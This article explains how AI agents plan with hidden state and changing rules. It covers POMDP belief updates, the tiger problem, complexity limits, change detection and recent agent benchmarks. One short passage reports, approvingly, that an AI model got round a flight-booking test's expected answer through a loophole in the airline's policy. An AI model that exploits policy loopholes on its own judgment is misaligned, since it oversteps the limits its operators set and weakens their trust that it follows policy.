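# How well AI agents plan when they cannot see everything and the rules change mid-task

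## Hidden states, changing rules and what counts as planning well

An AI agent pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and receiving the result. Most current agents are language models that use tools to type commands on a computer, click through web pages, query databases or make moves in a game. An agent plans when it chooses its next action by considering what that action will make possible or impossible later.

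Two conditions make planning hard almost everywhere outside textbook puzzles: the agent may not see everything that matters, and the rules may change during the task. The first is called partial observability. For example, a program that repairs servers has to infer a fault from an error message. The second is called nonstationarity, and it occurs when, for example, a software update gives an old command a new effect. Mathematical work on both conditions predates language models, and much of it comes from operations research and robotics. Researchers who test language-model agents still take their definitions from it.

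### Models, harnesses and plans

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when somebody puts a harness around it, which is software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes, carries out the actions it chooses and decides when to stop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes recovering from failures and checking results among the harness's functions. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out.

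*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times over, for a total of 8,025 runs. The choice of harness, together with how well it suited the particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The harness also affects partial observability directly because it determines what the model sees. If it cuts an old test result from the record to save space, the model can no longer use that result, and what looks like a memory failure in the model may be caused by a software setting.

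The state of an environment is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next. An observation is the information the agent receives. For an agent at a command line, the state includes every file, permission and running process on the machine, and the observation is the few lines the last command printed.

A plan in the ordinary sense, a fixed list of steps, seldom runs as expected when results are uncertain. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the standard account of the subject in AI, instead treats a plan as a mapping from situations to actions, which specifies what the agent does whatever happens. "Look in the drawer; if the key is there, take it, and if not, ask the caretaker" is a small plan in this sense.

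### The standard model and the belief

Their framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the present state came about. A POMDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
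- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

T, R and O together are the rules of the environment. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it needs something else to base its actions on. The obvious candidate is its best guess, and Kaelbling and colleagues explain why that is not enough. A robot in an office building might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it acts on the likelier floor alone, it throws away the fact that it ought to read a sign first. What the agent should keep is a belief b, a probability for every possible state. After each action a and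 observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The calculation has two steps, and both are necessary. The sum over s is the prediction step, in which the agent estimates which states its action has probably led to before it looks at the result. Multiplying by O is the correction step, which raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the rest. The divisor only makes the new probabilities add up to one. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) admit that an earlier version of *Belief-State Engine*, their system that does this arithmetic for a language model, left out the prediction step and gave wrong beliefs whenever the state could change.

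A belief computed this way contains all the past information that is useful for deciding what to do, so two agents with different histories but the same belief have the same best action. The framework also doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both. For example, asking for directions tells the robot where it is but also delays it.

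### The tiger problem

The best-known illustration, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has only two states. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It receives 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which takes away 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time.

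At the start the belief is 0.5 for each side, so opening a door at random has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Multiplying each side's belief by the probability of that sound gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for the left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the right, and dividing by their sum gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent would still lose on average even though it is probably right about the tiger. A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.97, and the expected reward to about +6.7.

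The agent's best long-run plan is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door with fewer sounds. The required lead depends heavily on the sensor's accuracy, and rises to five if each sound is right only 65% of the time.

By this first definition, an agent can plan well and still get a bad result. An agent that opens a door when its belief that the door is safe is 0.97 will meet the tiger about three times in a hundred, even though it planned well each time. An agent that opens a door at 0.5 and finds the reward planned badly and was lucky. The result of a single try is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent plans.

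### When the sensor fails without notice

Now suppose the sensor breaks before the first sound and reports left or right at random, but the agent isn't told. It listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times, which happens a quarter of the time with a random sensor. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85 and then 0.97, as before, and it calculates that opening the right-hand door is worth +6.7. The true probability is still 0.5, so opening that door is actually worth −45.

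According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent's belief matches the true probabilities only if the agent computes it from a correct model of how states change and how observations arise. Here the observation model, O, is wrong, so the same arithmetic gives a confident but unreliable estimate.

At the very beginning, before it has heard any sound, the agent knows just as little about the tiger, but its belief of 0.5 reflects this, so it gives up 1 point to listen instead of opening a door. An agent that knows the state is hidden loses a few points on listening, while one that hasn't noticed a rule change can incur the full penalty because it has no reason to check. With a working sensor, the agent listens about 2.7 times on average before the lead reaches two, and gains about 4 points per door. With the broken one, it listens 4 times on average and loses 49 points per door.

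The agent would not easily notice this, either. Chattopadhayay and Halder's software raises a flag when an observation arrives that the model rules out, a sure sign that the model is wrong. That can't happen here, because both sounds are possible under the old rule. The agent would have to judge from how often two successive sounds disagree, which is about 26% of the time with a good sensor and 50% with a broken one. Telling those rates apart takes a fair number of sounds, but an agent that follows the best plan for the old rule stops listening as soon as one side is two sounds ahead, which takes only four sounds on average with the broken sensor.

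### Four cases that tests often mix

The tiger problem can be varied to separate four situations that are easy to run together.

| Case | In the tiger problem | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, known rules | The agent knows the payoffs and the 85%, but not where the tiger is | Listen, update the belief, open a door |
| Unknown but fixed rules | Nobody gives the agent the sensor's accuracy, which never varies | Compare sounds with what lay behind the doors over many rounds, then plan |
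| Announced change | A message arrives: from now on the sounds are random | Drop the old plan and make a new one |
| Unannounced change | The sensor fails and no message arrives | Notice from results that something is wrong, find out what, then make a new plan |

*EvoBelief* (2026) places an agent in a small grid world where a rule changes without warning. The world has three keys and two rooms with a locked door between them. For the first twenty episodes only the blue key opens the door, and from the twenty-first only the green one does. The red key never works, although it matches the colour of the door.

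Other tests combine these difficulties, sometimes on purpose. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses among four strengths of intervention for a series of cases in fields such as finance or healthcare. A hidden rule determines which facts about a case matter, and in which direction. At some point, without notice, another fact replaces one of the relevant ones, and a second relevant fact reverses its effect. An agent may do badly because it never learned the first rule or because it didn't adapt to the change. A companion setting in which the rule never changes helps to separate these causes. The weakest models scored less than one point higher there, so the change can hardly explain their poor results, which came from not learning the first rule.

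In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the neatest comparison of announced and unannounced change. They took command-line tasks that a capable model had solved, found an assumption behind each solution (for example, that a certain folder accepts new files), and made it false while keeping the task solvable. They then tested each agent on the original task, the altered task, and the altered task with a sentence in the instructions stating what was different. On their main set of 140 tasks, that sentence recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover the change and the rest from having to work around it. However, the folder is read-only throughout the task. The change is relative to the habits the model acquired in training, which puts the test somewhere between an unknown fixed rule and an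 unannounced change.

### A changing rule as one more hidden variable

A changed rule can be treated mathematically as part of the hidden state. If whether the sensor works is also hidden in the tiger problem, there are four states instead of two, since the tiger can be on the left or right and the sensor can be good or broken. The rules of this larger problem never change, and the ordinary belief update applies.

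The more the agent suspects the sensor, the more the larger model protects it. If the agent starts with a 10% probability that the sensor is broken, two agreeing sounds raise its belief about the tiger's location to 0.94 instead of 0.97, and the expected reward for opening a door is about +3.1. If the starting probability is above roughly 18%, the expected reward is negative and the agent should keep listening, which will also tell it more about the sensor.

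*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) generalizes this idea. Its environment switches at random between a few modes, each with its own fixed rules. The agent sees the state but not the mode. For example, a lift controller may be serving a building in a morning rush, an evening rush or a quiet period, and must infer which one from the calls it receives. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops a similar model, with traffic and weather as the hidden conditions a self-driving car faces. In such models, the prediction step of the belief update accounts for the chance that the rules have switched since the last observation.

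One drawback of the equivalent POMDP is its size, since M modes and N states produce M × N hidden states. Choi and colleagues tried a traffic-light problem with 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, which becomes a POMDP with 24 hidden states and, by their formula, 1,152 transition probabilities to learn. Keeping the modes separate cuts that to 393, but finding the best plan is still hard. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) states that hidden-mode problems are PSPACE-complete, which means no efficient general method for solving them is known.

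The other requirement, that somebody know in advance what the modes might be, matters more for language-model agents. Choi and colleagues assumed that the number of modes was known, and they write that learning is impossible if the changes follow no regularity at all. *Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which the rules carry a time index and may differ at every step. Because this definition allows any change, it gives the agent no basis for predicting changes.

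The reduction is exact, but it does not solve the practical problem. The tiger agent failed because its model did not include the possibility that the sensor was broken. If the model had given that possibility even a modest probability, the agent could have treated the sensor's condition as another hidden fact to infer. An agent that works in an office or on a software project has no complete list of what might change, and how well it copes depends on whether it can add to its own list when results stop making sense.

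### What a test can measure

Success under these conditions draws on at least four abilities.

The first is gathering information, which means taking an action for what it reveals. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) separates this from planning towards the task, and describes a method that prompts the model to seek information before it proposes or revises a plan. In the tiger problem, the measure would be whether the agent listens and whether it stops listening at a sensible point.

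Keeping a belief is harder to observe, because the agent doesn't have to write it down. When it does make notes, it tends to record conclusions. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for storing inferences from noisy evidence as if they were facts. An agent that notes "the tiger is on the left" after one sound has recorded a probability of 0.85 as a certainty. When it reads the note later, it will open a door with an expected reward of −6.5.

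A test of whether agents notice rule changes must also penalize false alarms, because an agent that reports a change after every odd result will never miss one. Even a working sensor in the tiger problem is wrong 15% of the time, so one contradictory reading is weak evidence of a change. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes a change-detection task that penalizes false alarms. The agent first explores an environment, then enters a version in which one rule will change at some point. It must choose an action labelled "I found the change!" as soon as it detects the change, and it is penalized for choosing too early.

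Finally, replanning means replacing the remaining steps once an event has made them invalid. An agent can notice a change and still fail to replan. For example, it may read the error message from the read-only folder, comment on it, and try the same command again.

### Why one success rate is not enough

Suppose a task requires all four abilities and they fail independently. An agent that gets each one right 90% of the time will succeed on about 66% of tasks. An agent that is perfect at three and gets the fourth right 66% of the time will have about the same success rate, although it needs to improve at only one ability instead of four.

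Singh and colleagues found something similar in real data when they had a language model label each turn of their agents' work on the altered tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different at nearly the same rate, 80.6% and 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Someone who saw only their success rates, 74.5% and 35.5%, could tell that GPT-5.5 adapted much better, but might well conclude that Grok-4.20 overlooks changes and try to fix that instead of how it diagnoses them and revises its strategy.

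A success rate can also make an agent's planning look better than it is. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the tiger problem with GPT-4o, by now an old model, in one version with no memory and another that kept a running belief in words. Both versions opened a door after a single sensor reading, without ever choosing to listen, which carries a penalty. Both found the reward in 32 of 40 episodes, but their average score was −12 per episode because the penalty for opening the wrong door is much larger than the reward. A third version, to which the software supplied the exact belief, listened 1.45 times on average, succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes and finished with a net gain, though the size of that gain is uncertain with so few episodes.

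Sometimes an agent's score doesn't reflect how well it did. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Researchers have two main ways to explain an agent's overall score. They can change the conditions one at a time, as Wang and colleagues do in AdaExploreBench: one setting removes the rule change, another leaves past cases in view so that the agent need not collect its own evidence, and a third forces it to probe. If a change raises the score, that suggests which ability was lacking. Researchers can also read the record of each failed run and assign a cause. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of language models as long-term personal assistants, does this with human reviewers checking every label. Missing or unassembled information was the most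 frequent problem, at 30.2%, followed by failure to take or adjust an available action, at 21.3%. Errors in tracking the state accounted for only 6.4%. For another 21.3%, the reviewers could not establish any specific problem even with the whole record.

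## What mathematics proves about the difficulty

An agent may fail at a task because it plans badly or because the task is too hard for any planner. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem needs as it grows, can sometimes show which is the case. Nearly all its results on planning concern an agent that already knows the rules (T, R and O in the POMDP) and only has to work out what to do. The limits on how soon an agent can notice that the rules have changed are statistical.

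### What hidden states do to the cost of planning

Planning is relatively easy when the agent can see the state. A method called dynamic programming starts at the last step, finds the best action in every state, and works backwards, reusing the values it has already computed. With at most K states, K actions and K steps, this takes around K⁴ operations, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026). For K = 100, that is 100 million operations, which take a laptop about a second.

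Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the agent has only partial observations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in the class. Nobody has proved that such problems lack an efficient general method, but hardly any computer scientists expect to find one.

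Planning without seeing everything is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the standard example of a hard problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables in a logical formula satisfies every clause, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the planning version, the environment secretly picks one clause at random. The agent sets the variables one by one, sees nothing along the way, and receives a reward at the end if the secret clause holds. It can be certain of the reward only if its settings satisfy all the clauses, so an agent that always finds the best plan can also solve 3-SAT.

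In this game the agent is blind, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that blind planning is NP-complete, which is probably easier than PSPACE-complete. Receiving observations probably makes planning harder because the agent needs a good reply to every sequence of observations that might arrive, whereas a blind agent needs only one list of actions.

Preparation probably doesn't remove the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an agent that can compute for as long as it likes beforehand, but must then act with moderate memory and computation at each step, most likely cannot follow the best plan in general. Training a model is a form of computing beforehand, so this result also applies to trained models.

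Finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard in general. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) report in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that the 1987 proof ruled out only extremely precise approximations, but later researchers showed that coming within a fixed distance of the best value is PSPACE-hard too.

All this assumes a limited number of steps. Without a limit, as Golowich and colleagues note, whether any plan reaches a given value is undecidable, which means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. This matters little in practice if later rewards are discounted, meaning they count for less, because an agent can then ignore the distant future and still compute a plan arbitrarily close to the best. Without discounting, the agent can't ignore the distant future this way, and the question is undecidable even when the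 world has only seven states and five actions and the agent sees nothing.

### Too many histories and too many beliefs

The best action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step can have 10²⁰ different histories after ten steps. Researchers call this the curse of history.

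The belief partly solves this problem because it can replace the whole history. In the tiger problem, the belief is a single number, and a table that lists it in steps of one percentage point has 101 rows. With ten hidden states, the table would need about 4.3 trillion rows, one for each way to divide 100 percentage points among the states. The number of rows grows exponentially as states are added, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

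Updating a belief takes little computation each time, roughly S² multiplications for S states. Looking ahead takes much more, because the agent has to consider the beliefs it might hold later, for every action it might take and every observation that might follow.

### Observations that reveal enough

In the 3-SAT game, the agent learns nothing about the secret clause until it is too late. Golowich and colleagues remarked that the simpler of the 1987 constructions shares this extreme feature, and they asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, observability, compares any two beliefs b and b′ about the current state. Each belief implies a forecast of the observation, f(b) or f(b′), which gives a probability for every possible observation. The condition is

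‖f(b) − f(b′)‖₁ ≥ γ × ‖b − b′‖₁

for every pair of beliefs, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and γ is a number above 0. Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore lead to forecasts that differ at least γ times as much. The sensor in the tiger problem, which is right 85% of the time, has γ = 0.7. If two beliefs about the left-hand side differ by 10 percentage points, their forecasts of a sound from the left differ by 7. A sensor that is right 65% of the time has γ = 0.3, and a random one has γ = 0.

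Observability helps because it makes old information stop mattering. Suppose one agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left and another starts with 0.9. If both hear the tiger on the left twice, their beliefs rise to 0.97 and 0.997, so their starting beliefs hardly matter any more. Golowich and colleagues proved that under observability such differences shrink exponentially fast on average, whatever the agent does and however the state changes.

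An agent can then keep only a window of recent actions and observations, pretend that it knew nothing before the window began, and plan by dynamic programming over all possible windows. With S states, A actions, O possible observations and H steps, this gives a plan within ε of the best in time

H × (O × A)^(C log(SH/ε) / γ⁴)

where C is a constant. Growth of this kind is quasipolynomial, which is faster than any fixed power but much slower than exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

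The constants in this result are enormous, though. The proof guarantees shrinkage of only a fraction γ⁴/2⁴⁰ at each step, so the guaranteed window for the tiger sensor would be trillions of steps long, while the two agents in the example needed two sounds.

The condition can also fail when every state produces a different pattern of observations. Suppose a server has one of three faults. A disk fault always produces error message A, a memory fault always produces message B, and a network fault produces either with equal probability. These patterns all differ, but an agent that gives even odds to disk and memory forecasts the same messages as an agent that is sure of the network fault, so γ is 0. γ is also 0 whenever there are fewer possible observations than states.

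### Planning with a guess that is sometimes right

Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition that the server example does meet. It uses a decoder, a rule that guesses the state from the latest observation alone and may choose randomly. A problem is ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ whatever the true state is. For the server, the decoder can guess "disk" or "network" with equal probability after message A, and "memory" or "network" after message B. It is right half the time for every fault, so ρ = 1/2.

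Any problem meets the condition for some ρ, since a blind guess among S states is right with probability 1/S. The condition is useful only when ρ stays well above zero as the problem grows.

Suppose ρ = 1/2 and the agent makes one such guess after every observation. The chance that its last 20 guesses were all wrong is at most about one in a million, so it almost certainly guessed the state correctly at least once in that time. If it knew which correct guess was the latest, it could forget everything earlier and compute its present belief from that state and the actions and observations since.

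The agent doesn't know which guess was correct, so it considers every possible time for the latest correct guess, from the current step back to L steps ago. For each possible time, it can compute a belief from the recent record alone. Its overall belief is the average of these beliefs, each weighted by the probability that the corresponding time is the true one.

The weights do depend on the older history, so the recent record is not quite enough by itself. But there are only about L of them, and the agent can update them after each observation without looking further back. Rounding them to a grid leaves a finite number of memory states, and dynamic programming can work through those. The time is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem multiplied by

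(C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε) / ρ)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. This is again quasipolynomial as long as ρ is fixed.

The length of the record in the proof is L = (2/ρ) × ln(4H²/ε), rounded up. With ρ = 1/2, a task of H = 100 steps worth up to one point each, and a tolerated loss of ε = 1 point in total, L is 43. For a task of 10,000 steps, it is only 80. These records are short compared with the whole history, but with ten states, ten actions and ten observations, a record of 43 steps can still take about 10¹²⁹ forms, too many for any computer to list. The theorem removes the exponential growth in principle, but it is not a practical planning program.

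Any problem that is observable with a given γ is decodable with ρ at least γ²/9. Decodability is also easier to check, because a computer can find the best ρ efficiently, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. Dobson and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a narrower case, which they then generalised.

Treating a possible rule change as part of the hidden state weakens both conditions, which these algorithms rely on. When the agent knows that its sensor works, the tiger problem has γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.85. The larger version, where the sensor may be broken, has four states but still only two sounds. Its γ is 0, and its best possible ρ is about 0.31, not much better than the 0.25 of a blind guess.

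### Repairing a plan after one small change

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied how much work a change requires in favourable circumstances. Their agent sees the state, has already solved the original problem, and learns exactly what has changed. The change is as small as possible, moving some probability from one outcome to another for one action in one state. The agent must then correct its estimate of the reward it can expect from the starting state.

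They concluded that, in the worst case, each correction takes an average time, over a long series of changes, close to S × A × H (the number of states, actions and steps multiplied together), so the agent might as well start again. Accepting a rough answer would not make corrections faster, because the same bound applies to an agent that only has to tell an expected reward of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100. A road network gives some idea of why corrections take so long, since closing one bridge can change the best route from almost everywhere.

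The proof turns a search problem into a series of rule changes. The problem is to determine, given two collections of n sets, whether any set in one collection lies inside a set in the other. Papadimitriou and Peng built one collection into the environment, so that the agent's choices amount to picking a set from it. They then introduced the sets in the other collection one at a time by changing which outcomes lead to the reward. After each round of changes, the expected reward is high only if there is a match. If correcting for each change took little computation, one could use this process to solve the search problem in far fewer than n² steps, which an assumption called the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) rules out.

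Adding a new action is much easier to handle. Papadimitriou and Peng gave an algorithm that keeps the estimate accurate to within ε in about H⁵/ε³ time per added action, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. An agent can always ignore a new action, so adding one never lowers the value of a state. The algorithm updates other states only when a value has risen enough to matter, which can happen only a limited number of times because values are bounded and never fall. This argument fails when an existing action changes, because values can then fall as well as rise. Replanning is therefore easier for an agent that gains a tool than for one whose existing tool starts to behave differently.

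### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

SETH is a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. SETH adds that as clauses are allowed to contain more conditions, the time needed approaches 2ⁿ, the time it takes to try every setting of the variables. Golowich and colleagues proved that if ETH is true, no algorithm for observable problems can be much faster than their own. Dobson and colleagues extended that bound to decodable problems.

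Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of this in late October 2026, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT, and its variants with longer clauses, in roughly 2^(n × log log n ÷ √(log n)) time. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but this is enough to refute ETH, which required it to be at least a fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation that an internal Claude model found without human input.

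The consequences for planning are narrow. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that if SETH holds, repairs are slow. The proof is still valid, but SETH is false, so the theorem no longer shows whether repairs are slow. The bound of Golowich and colleagues also depends on a false premise.

| Result | Assumption | Status since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with hidden states over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard | None | Stands |
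| Without a limit on steps, whether a plan reaches a given value is undecidable | None | Stands |
| Observable and decodable problems have quasipolynomial planners | None | Stands |
| No planner for those problems is much faster | ETH | Open |
| Repairing a value estimate after one change costs almost S × A × H | SETH | Open |
| Adding an action is cheap | None | Stands |

None of this provides a faster planner, because the proofs show how to use a fast planner to solve 3-SAT quickly, but not the reverse. Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. Papadimitriou and Peng, for instance, needed SETH only to conclude that matching the sets takes about n² steps, so anyone who finds that conclusion plausible without SETH can keep their bound.

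Something similar probably holds for observable problems. Bounds like the one Golowich and colleagues proved normally come from encoding a formula with n variables as a planning problem of size about 2^√n. If theirs does too, a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(c√n) time for some constant c, far faster than the October algorithm.

The October algorithm is also useless at any realistic problem size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version that reaches the stated speed just tries every possibility until the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

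PSPACE-hardness depends on neither hypothesis. It would stop mattering in practice only if someone found an efficient method for every problem in PSPACE, and the October result is far from doing that. Fortnow points out that it offers nothing new even for some well-known problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem.

### How long it takes to notice a change

An agent that has to discover a change for itself has limited evidence, and a faster computer doesn't give it more. Suppose a tool's failure rate jumps from 10% to 50% at some point. The agent's delay in detecting the jump is meaningful only alongside a limit on false alarms, such as an average of one per 1,000 uses while the tool is still working normally.

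A good way to do this is CUSUM, a procedure that keeps a running score. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how many times more likely that result is at the new failure rate than at the old one. A failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, a success subtracts ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and the score never drops below zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln(1000), about 6.9.

While the tool works normally, the score falls by an average of 0.37 per use, so it stays near zero most of the time. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.51 per use. It then takes about 6.9 ÷ 0.51, or 13 to 14 uses, to reach 6.9.

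The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do substantially better when false alarms have to be rare. In general the shortest delay, judged for a change that comes at the worst moment, is about

ln(N) ÷ D

where N is the average number of uses between false alarms and D is the average rise in the score after the change, which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, so 13 to 14 is an estimate. It is also the figure for a detector that knows both failure rates in advance, and an agent that has to find out what the new behaviour looks like will generally need longer.

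The delay in detecting a change depends mostly on how different the new behaviour is. If the tool stops working, three failures in a row are enough to detect it. If its failure rate rises only from 10% to 20%, the delay is about 156 uses, which is longer than many tasks last. Reducing false alarms from one per thousand uses to one per million only doubles the delay.

How quickly an agent notices a change also depends on what it monitors. If the tiger agent with the broken sensor counted how often successive sounds disagree, it would need about 50 pairs of sounds to notice the fault, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 pairs. If it instead recorded how often it met a tiger, it would need only six or seven doors, because the share of wrong openings jumps from 3% to 50% when the sensor breaks. But it loses 49 points on average with each of those doors, so it would still lose about 300 points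 before noticing the fault.

### When the rules keep changing

For changes that continue throughout a task, researchers usually measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that always knew the current rules and followed the best plan for them. Papadimitriou and Peng quote a bound that Mao and colleagues proved in 2021 for an agent that sees the state. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, its total regret after T steps is at most

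S^(1/3) × A^(1/3) × Δ^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3)

where Δ measures how much the rules change in total over the whole period.

If the rules change for a while and then settle down, Δ stays the same when the agent runs 1,000 times as long. The bound on total loss grows only 100 times, so the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth, and it keeps falling toward zero as the run gets longer. If the rules keep changing at a steady rate, Δ and the bound on total loss both grow 1,000 times, so the bound on average loss per step doesn't fall.

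This is an upper bound on one algorithm's loss, and another algorithm might lose less. But some steady loss is plausibly unavoidable because of the detection delay. If a change like the tool failure happened every 100 uses, an agent with even a nearly ideal detector would rely on outdated rules for 13 or 14 of those uses.

Mao and colleagues' algorithm discards what it has learned and starts again once enough change may have built up. Papadimitriou and Peng took their result as support for this approach, and suggested alternating between exploring after each change and restarting once exploration stops helping. The premise of their complexity argument for restarting no longer stands, but old experience can still mislead an agent after the rules that produced it have changed.

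### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

PSPACE-hardness applies to every planner, people included, and neither larger models nor more computing power will remove it. But it doesn't show that any particular task is hard. Dobson and colleagues point out that many problems that are hard in the worst case can be solved efficiently in practice, because real examples have more structure. An agent at a command line can often print the file it is unsure about, so that part of the state is no longer hidden. Papadimitriou and Peng also treat a worst-case theorem as a warning that doesn't settle how hard a problem is in practice.

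Computational complexity also doesn't explain an agent's failure on a small problem. The tiger problem has two states, and a short calculation gives the best plan, so mathematical limits don't account for GPT-4o's hasty choices in Chattopadhayay and Halder's experiment. The same is true of any test small enough for an ordinary program to compute the best plan.

In another respect, the theorems understate the difficulty, because they assume that the agent knows T, R and O. An agent working with unfamiliar software has to find out what its actions do before it can plan with them, and it may never learn the probabilities accurately.

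The detection delay is the limit most likely to matter in everyday work, since it applies even to a single unreliable tool. An agent can't shorten it by thinking for longer, but it can with a more informative observation. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, for example, the error message from the read-only folder would almost never appear if the folder accepted new files, so one such message is enough evidence that it doesn't. An agent that keeps trying to write to the folder after that is adding a delay that the statistical limit doesn't require.

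## Experiments with hidden state and fixed rules

The simplest way to test how an agent copes with hidden state is to tell it the rules, keep them fixed and hide part of the map. Researchers have mostly done this in small artificial worlds, where many language models repeat themselves and get stuck. In December 2026, a much larger test on a simulated company network found almost the opposite.

### A grid seen through a small window

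In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) had nine language models steer a simulated robot around a 19-by-21 grid. At each step the model receives the map as rows of characters, with W for a wall and a question mark for a cell the robot hasn't seen, and it answers up, down, left or right. Each move reveals the 5-by-5 square around the robot, and revealed cells stay on the map. The prompt states all the rules, so the model doesn't have to discover them as it does in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The model is not allowed to write code or use tools.

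The models had two tasks, with a limit of 400 steps for each. In exploration, the robot has to reveal the whole grid. In navigation, it has to reach a goal that is marked on the map from the start, but most of the walls on the way are hidden at first. The table gives the share of navigation runs that succeeded when the prompt contained no worked examples, with the average number of steps in those runs in brackets.

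| | Single barrier | S-shaped channel | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (48) | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (29) | 100% (52) | 100% (43) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (60) | 0% | 100% (56) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% (189) | 0% | 30% (207) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% (60) | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) |

The three models at the top are reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. This training isn't sufficient for a top score, since DeepSeek-R1 had it too and isn't among the three. The perfect scores also leave the models' true success rates uncertain, because each model had at most 13 tries per layout. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would get 13 out of 13 about 5% of the time.

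The shortest path is 24 to 26 steps long in every layout, so GPT-5 took nearly twice as many steps as necessary in the channel. This comparison is harsh, because no planner that has to find the walls by walking up to them could reliably take the shortest path. It would be fairer to compare GPT-5 with a standard robotics program that replans as the map fills in, such as D* Lite. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately left these programs out to study what models do without tools, so their results don't show how much of the detour was due to bad planning.

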